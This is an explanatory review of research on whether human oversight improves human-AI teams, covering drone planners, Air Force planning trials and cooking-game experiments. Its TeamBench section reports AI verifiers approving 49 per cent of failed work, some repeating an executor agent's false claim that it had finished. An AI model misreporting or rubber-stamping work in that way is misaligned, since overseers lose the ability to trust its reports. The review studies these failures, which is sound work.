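Complementarity means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that also counts a tie with the better of the two.

Complementarity is possible only if the person and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose the operator and the software each judge whether each of 100 roofs is occupied. The operator is right about 70 and the software about 80.

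| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 60 | 10 |
| Operator wrong | 20 | 10 |

The person and the software agree on 70 roofs, and both are wrong about ten of those. They disagree on the other 30, and the team's score depends on how it settles them. If the team always follows the software, it gets 80 roofs right. If it tosses a coin, it gets about 75. If it always picked the correct answer of the two, it would get 90.

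The team has to settle more than 20 of the 30 disagreements correctly to score higher than the software alone. If it settles 18 correctly, it scores 78, which is better than the operator alone but worse than the software.

It gets harder for an operator to improve on the software's results as the software gets better. Suppose the software is right about 95 of 100 roofs and the operator is right about 70. They might then disagree about 31 roofs, with the software right about 28 of them. To improve on the software, the operator would have to pick the right answer in more than 90 per cent of these disagreements, although she is right only 70 per cent of the time by herself.

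### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

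The results depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

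Combining humans and AI lowered performance on decisions, such as diagnosing a patient. Combinations did significantly better on creating content, such as writing, than on decisions. But only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain on those tasks was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

The analysis is weak evidence about an operator directing drones. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Few of the tasks were fast or continuous, and some used material that does not change while the person works, such as hotel reviews. The analysis also compares each human-AI team with the person or the AI alone, not with the same team without steering.

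Human-AI combinations did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better than the person, which is a reason not to assume that a person should have the final say. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so there are probably more such tasks now.

### Guiding a planner for uncrewed vehicles

One experiment came closer to isolating control over moving machines. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues had each participant supervise three aircraft and a boat in a simulated mission. The vehicles had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

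The vehicles divided the work among themselves by auction, with each task going to the highest bidder. Each vehicle bid for the tasks that would add most to its own plan. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second. A vehicle with time to spare searched for new targets, but it planned only four positions ahead because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. With three choices at each position, there are 81 paths over four positions and 59,049 over ten.

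This limit gave the operator a useful role. If she saw that the vehicles were not searching a distant corner of the map, she could add a search task there, and the vehicles would assign the task among themselves. She could also try out changes to a proposed schedule before approving it.

Cummings and colleagues compared nine participants who worked with the planner in this way with one "perfectly obedient" operator. The obedient operator approved every schedule immediately, without changing any or adding search tasks. The nine participants changed about 30 per cent of the schedules.

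| Measure | Difference when operators guided the planner |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with a new schedule every 30 or 45 seconds, but no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

People helped with deciding where to look, a task the planner handled short-sightedly. They added little to tracking, which the planner already did well, or to positioning the armed aircraft, which followed fixed rules.

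The size of the gain is much less certain. Cummings and colleagues excluded 22 of the 31 participants, who had ignored the planner's prompts or followed them only some of the time. The other nine were also the best performers, so the experiment shows what good operators can add. The average gain across all 31 would probably have been smaller. The nine also played more video games than average and had no military experience, which makes them an odd sample for a military system.

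The obedient operator neither changed schedules nor added searches, so the comparison also can't show which kind of steering accounted for the extra targets.

Giving operators more control over a planner doesn't always improve mission results. For example, operators who could set several priorities for a similar planner did not get significantly better results than those who could set only one.

### How often to ask for input

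In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart prompted participants to review a planner's schedules every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. More frequent prompts led to a higher workload and worse performance. The planner could produce a new schedule about every ten seconds, far more often than a person could consider one. About 35 per cent of the participants found the planner frustrating.

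Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then gave 29 operators a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. Each operator played three 15-minute missions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

| Starting interval | Typical interval over the mission (median) | Results |
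|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30 s | Fewest targets found, and least time spent tracking them |
| 45 s | 45 s | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 s | 93 s | About as good as 45 s for finding and tracking |

The dial didn't improve performance overall, though it kept workload about the same at all three starting intervals. Operators used it in 62 per cent of missions but tended to stay close to the interval they started with, so a designer who picks a default is choosing for many users.

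Clare and colleagues conclude that performance was highest with a 45-second start, but that condition was clearly best on only one of four measures, and the area searched did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The evidence is stronger that every 30 seconds was too often.

It is less clear why the frequent prompts did harm. On average, operators opened the scheduling screen about equally often whatever the starting interval, so they weren't simply spending more time on schedules. The prompts may have distracted operators even when they ignored them. Each came with a sound and a button that turned green, and an operator identifying a target would have had to decide whether to stop.

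Very infrequent prompts also had a drawback. Operators generally looked for a better schedule before the full 120 seconds had passed, and Clare and colleagues suggest they may have been bored. This is less of a problem than prompting too often, because operators can ask for a new schedule if they want one.

As the floodwater rises, the software could find a slightly better search order every few seconds. It should prompt the operator only when the improvement is large or a decision is urgent.

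### Advice with unreliable confidence

When a person and an AI disagree, the decision can go to whichever is more confident. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 100 online participants and analysed the results of the 80 who were attentive and accurate enough. In each trial, the participant drove two simulated robots through a doorway, then judged which one responded to the controls with less delay. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer.

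The AI was right 70 per cent of the time for all 80 participants. Its confidence was a fairly good guide to when it was right for 42 of them, but almost no guide for the other 38. The researchers created the two versions by copying confidence ratings from earlier participants who were good or bad at judging their own accuracy.

Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one about four times as often as the reverse when the AI's confidence was reliable, but helpful and harmful changes were almost equally common when it was unreliable. The AI's answers were equally accurate in both cases, so the difference came from how well its confidence indicated when to believe it.

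Choosing the more confident answer, whether the person's or the AI's, was right 75.0 per cent of the time when the AI's confidence was reliable and 70.5 per cent when it was unreliable. The AI alone scored 70 per cent, and the task adjusted its difficulty to keep people near 70 per cent too, so unreliable confidence removed nearly all the benefit of having the two answers.

Nguyen and colleagues claim that a badly calibrated AI makes a team perform worse than its better member, but their evidence is weak. It comes from virtual teams, which they made by pairing recorded answers, and they describe the better member's lead as slight. They report a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but their test statistic (t = −1.15) would correspond to a p-value of about 0.25, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

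The study also provides some evidence against giving the person the final say. With the reliable version, the confidence rule scored 64.3 per cent and the participants' final choices scored 60.2. These lower figures presumably cover only the trials where the participant and the AI disagreed. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 42 per cent of trials, so a four-point gap in those trials amounts to less than two points overall.

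Participants drove the robots but did not control the AI. They chose between two answers after the driving was over, so the study covers how people decide whom to believe but not how they correct a system while it acts. If a drone reported "Alive: likely" over a roof that a caller said was empty, an operator would have to do both at once.

### The US Air Force's planning trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the official account of the third trial. Seven teams of developers, six of them from companies, brought AI tools to Las Vegas to work on military planning problems with American, Canadian and British personnel. Typical problems included finding new bases for aircraft and planning a long-range strike with supporting refuelling and electronic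 warfare.

People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and valid.

These figures compare people in general with the best of several machines. Henley gives no success rate for the other tools or for the best group of people, so the typical gap could be much smaller. Henley also doesn't state how many people took part, how many plans they made, what made a plan viable, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine.

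The project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, described further limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. For security reasons, everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the data they normally used.

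Both people and machines received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered some of the material when they had to hurry. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had adjusted the spreadsheets in its copy and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, so the score reflects a good deal of human preparation. According to Breaking Defense, producing these plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that it can carry out.

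The machine's advantage may still be genuine. Real planners also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. But the trial compared people with machines, although its title refers to teaming, and there is no figure for how well people did when they used the tools.

The second trial, in July 2025, had the same gap. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes final demonstrations that compared people alone with people using the tools on speed, quantity and quality, but it gives results only for the machines. The machines made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as teams of people and were about as accurate.

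Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need nearly 17 hours to read 6,000 of them. Software would have to select a few for the officer to consider, so the quality of that selection would matter more than the number of solutions produced.

The Air Force planned another series for 2026. The Air Force would learn more from it by giving the same problems to three groups: one that uses the tools as advisers, one that can also redirect them while they plan, and one that forwards their best plan unchanged.

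### When a reviewer makes things worse

A person who reviews the best tool's plans can make the results worse. If 97 plans out of 100 are good, there are only three to fix. A reviewer who fixes all three but spoils four good ones leaves the team with 96 good plans.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this kind of loss in *TeamBench*, where the reviewer was another AI. They split software tasks between a planner that reads the requirements, an executor that does the work and a verifier that approves or rejects it. Access controls stopped each agent from doing another's job. In tests on 155 tasks with the same language model in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points out of 100.

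Across a wider set of models, verifiers approved 49 per cent of the failed work on which they gave a verdict. Some approved it without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. People showed a similar weakness in a study of 40 sessions with the same roles. Those paired with agents often approved work quickly, while those working alone went through the task themselves.

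The teams of agents helped most on tasks where a single agent did worst. On the fifth of tasks where a single agent scored lowest, the full team scored 15.7 points higher. On the three fifths where a single agent scored highest, the team scored about 7 to 10 points lower. This resembles what Vaccaro and colleagues found for people, but chance probably exaggerates the pattern. The tasks on which a single agent scored worst will include some on which it was unlucky, and almost any second attempt at those will look better.

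### Games that test something else

Many experiments on human–AI teams use *Overcooked*, a video game in which players share a kitchen and score points by delivering dishes. It seems a good test of control under time pressure because players must coordinate as the game runs. Two 2026 studies show how details of the setup can change what it tests.

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) had 30 people play a game with three different AI partners, either alone or in pairs. The partner Sheng and Paleja developed did significantly better than the other two in one of the game's three kitchens when one person played, and in a different kitchen when two did. But the game moved forward only after every player had chosen an action, so players had no time limit for intervening and lost nothing by taking 20 seconds to think.

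"Steering" in this study also means almost the opposite of steering by an operator, because the software steered the team. During training, the software learned to recognise how strong teams play and earned a reward for moving the current game towards that pattern. Sheng and Paleja also compared AI partners with one another, which shows which partner is best but not whether human control helps.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested a new agent with 25 people in a real-time cooking game that allowed 40 seconds to deliver each dish. The person and the agent had to settle on one of three recipes, communicating only through their actions. Teams delivered 79.6 per cent of dishes with the new agent and 52.0 per cent with the strongest alternative, and people felt less rushed with the new agent.

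This resulted from training in two stages. The researchers first trained simulated partners with agents that always made the same dish, so the partners learned to wait, see what the other player was making and follow. They then trained the final agent with these partners. It learned to go first, since otherwise both players would wait. With new simulated partners, it chose first in about 80 per cent of games, and when it led, the partner usually followed.

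This shows good teamwork, but not that people could direct the agent. A dish counted only if it contained the ingredient the participant had picked up, and participants could get the same score by copying the agent's choice as by getting the agent to follow theirs.

A small change would let the game test whether human direction helps. Fifteen seconds into a dish, the participant's screen could show that the customer has changed the order, while the agent receives no message. Researchers could then measure how often the right dish arrives and how long the agent takes to switch to the new order. In half the games, the agent would ignore the participant's attempts to redirect it. Comparing the two sets of games would show how much control improves results, and repeating the test with 20, 10 and 5 seconds left would show how quickly that benefit shrinks as time runs out.

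Training experiments can also be mistaken for tests of live control. For example, GUIDE's software learned faster in the maze games with a person's scores, which shows the value of human teaching but not of being able to correct the software during use.

### Where control has helped and where it has hurt

The studies differ too much to average, but they suggest some conditions that affect whether human control improves results. Several tested advice or review rather than steering, and in two the supervisor was an AI.

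| Condition | Result | Study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can see a need that the planner overlooks | Helped: up to 50% more targets found | Cummings and colleagues | Only the nine best of 31 operators |
| The work follows fixed rules or needs rapid calculation | No gain in tracking or destroying targets | Cummings and colleagues | The planner left little room to improve tracking |
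| The system asks for input very often | Hurt: fewest targets found with a 30-second start | Clare and colleagues | Operators could change the interval |
| The person is better than the AI at the task | Helped: the team beat both | Vaccaro and colleagues | Mostly final decisions, with no steering |
| The AI is better than the person | Hurt: the team did worse than the AI alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | The same |
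| The AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy | Hurt: 70.5% right, against 75.0% with reliable confidence | Nguyen and colleagues | A rule combined the answers |
| The reviewer approves too easily | Hurt: scores rose 5.5 points without the reviewer | Kim and colleagues | The reviewer was an AI |
| The supervisor has learned when to step in | Helped: 6.7 points, against 1.8 before training | Shen and colleagues | The supervisor was an AI |

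Two of these results seem to conflict. The trained supervisor model in Shen and colleagues' experiments still helped when it intervened at every handover between agents, but human operators did worse when they were prompted every 30 seconds. The likely reason is that the model had no other tasks, whereas an operator has to stop looking at something else to check a schedule and so needs a stronger reason to intervene.

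Results for the better and worse partner need careful interpretation when a job has several parts, because the better partner may differ from one part to another. The drones are much better than the operator at avoiding walls, but the operator is much more likely to know that the care home has lost its generator. If a study counted only the roofs searched, the drones might score higher, and a designer might wrongly conclude that no one should intervene. The vehicle experiment avoided this mistake by measuring searching, tracking and destroying separately. It showed that operators improved the search but made no measurable improvement to the other two.
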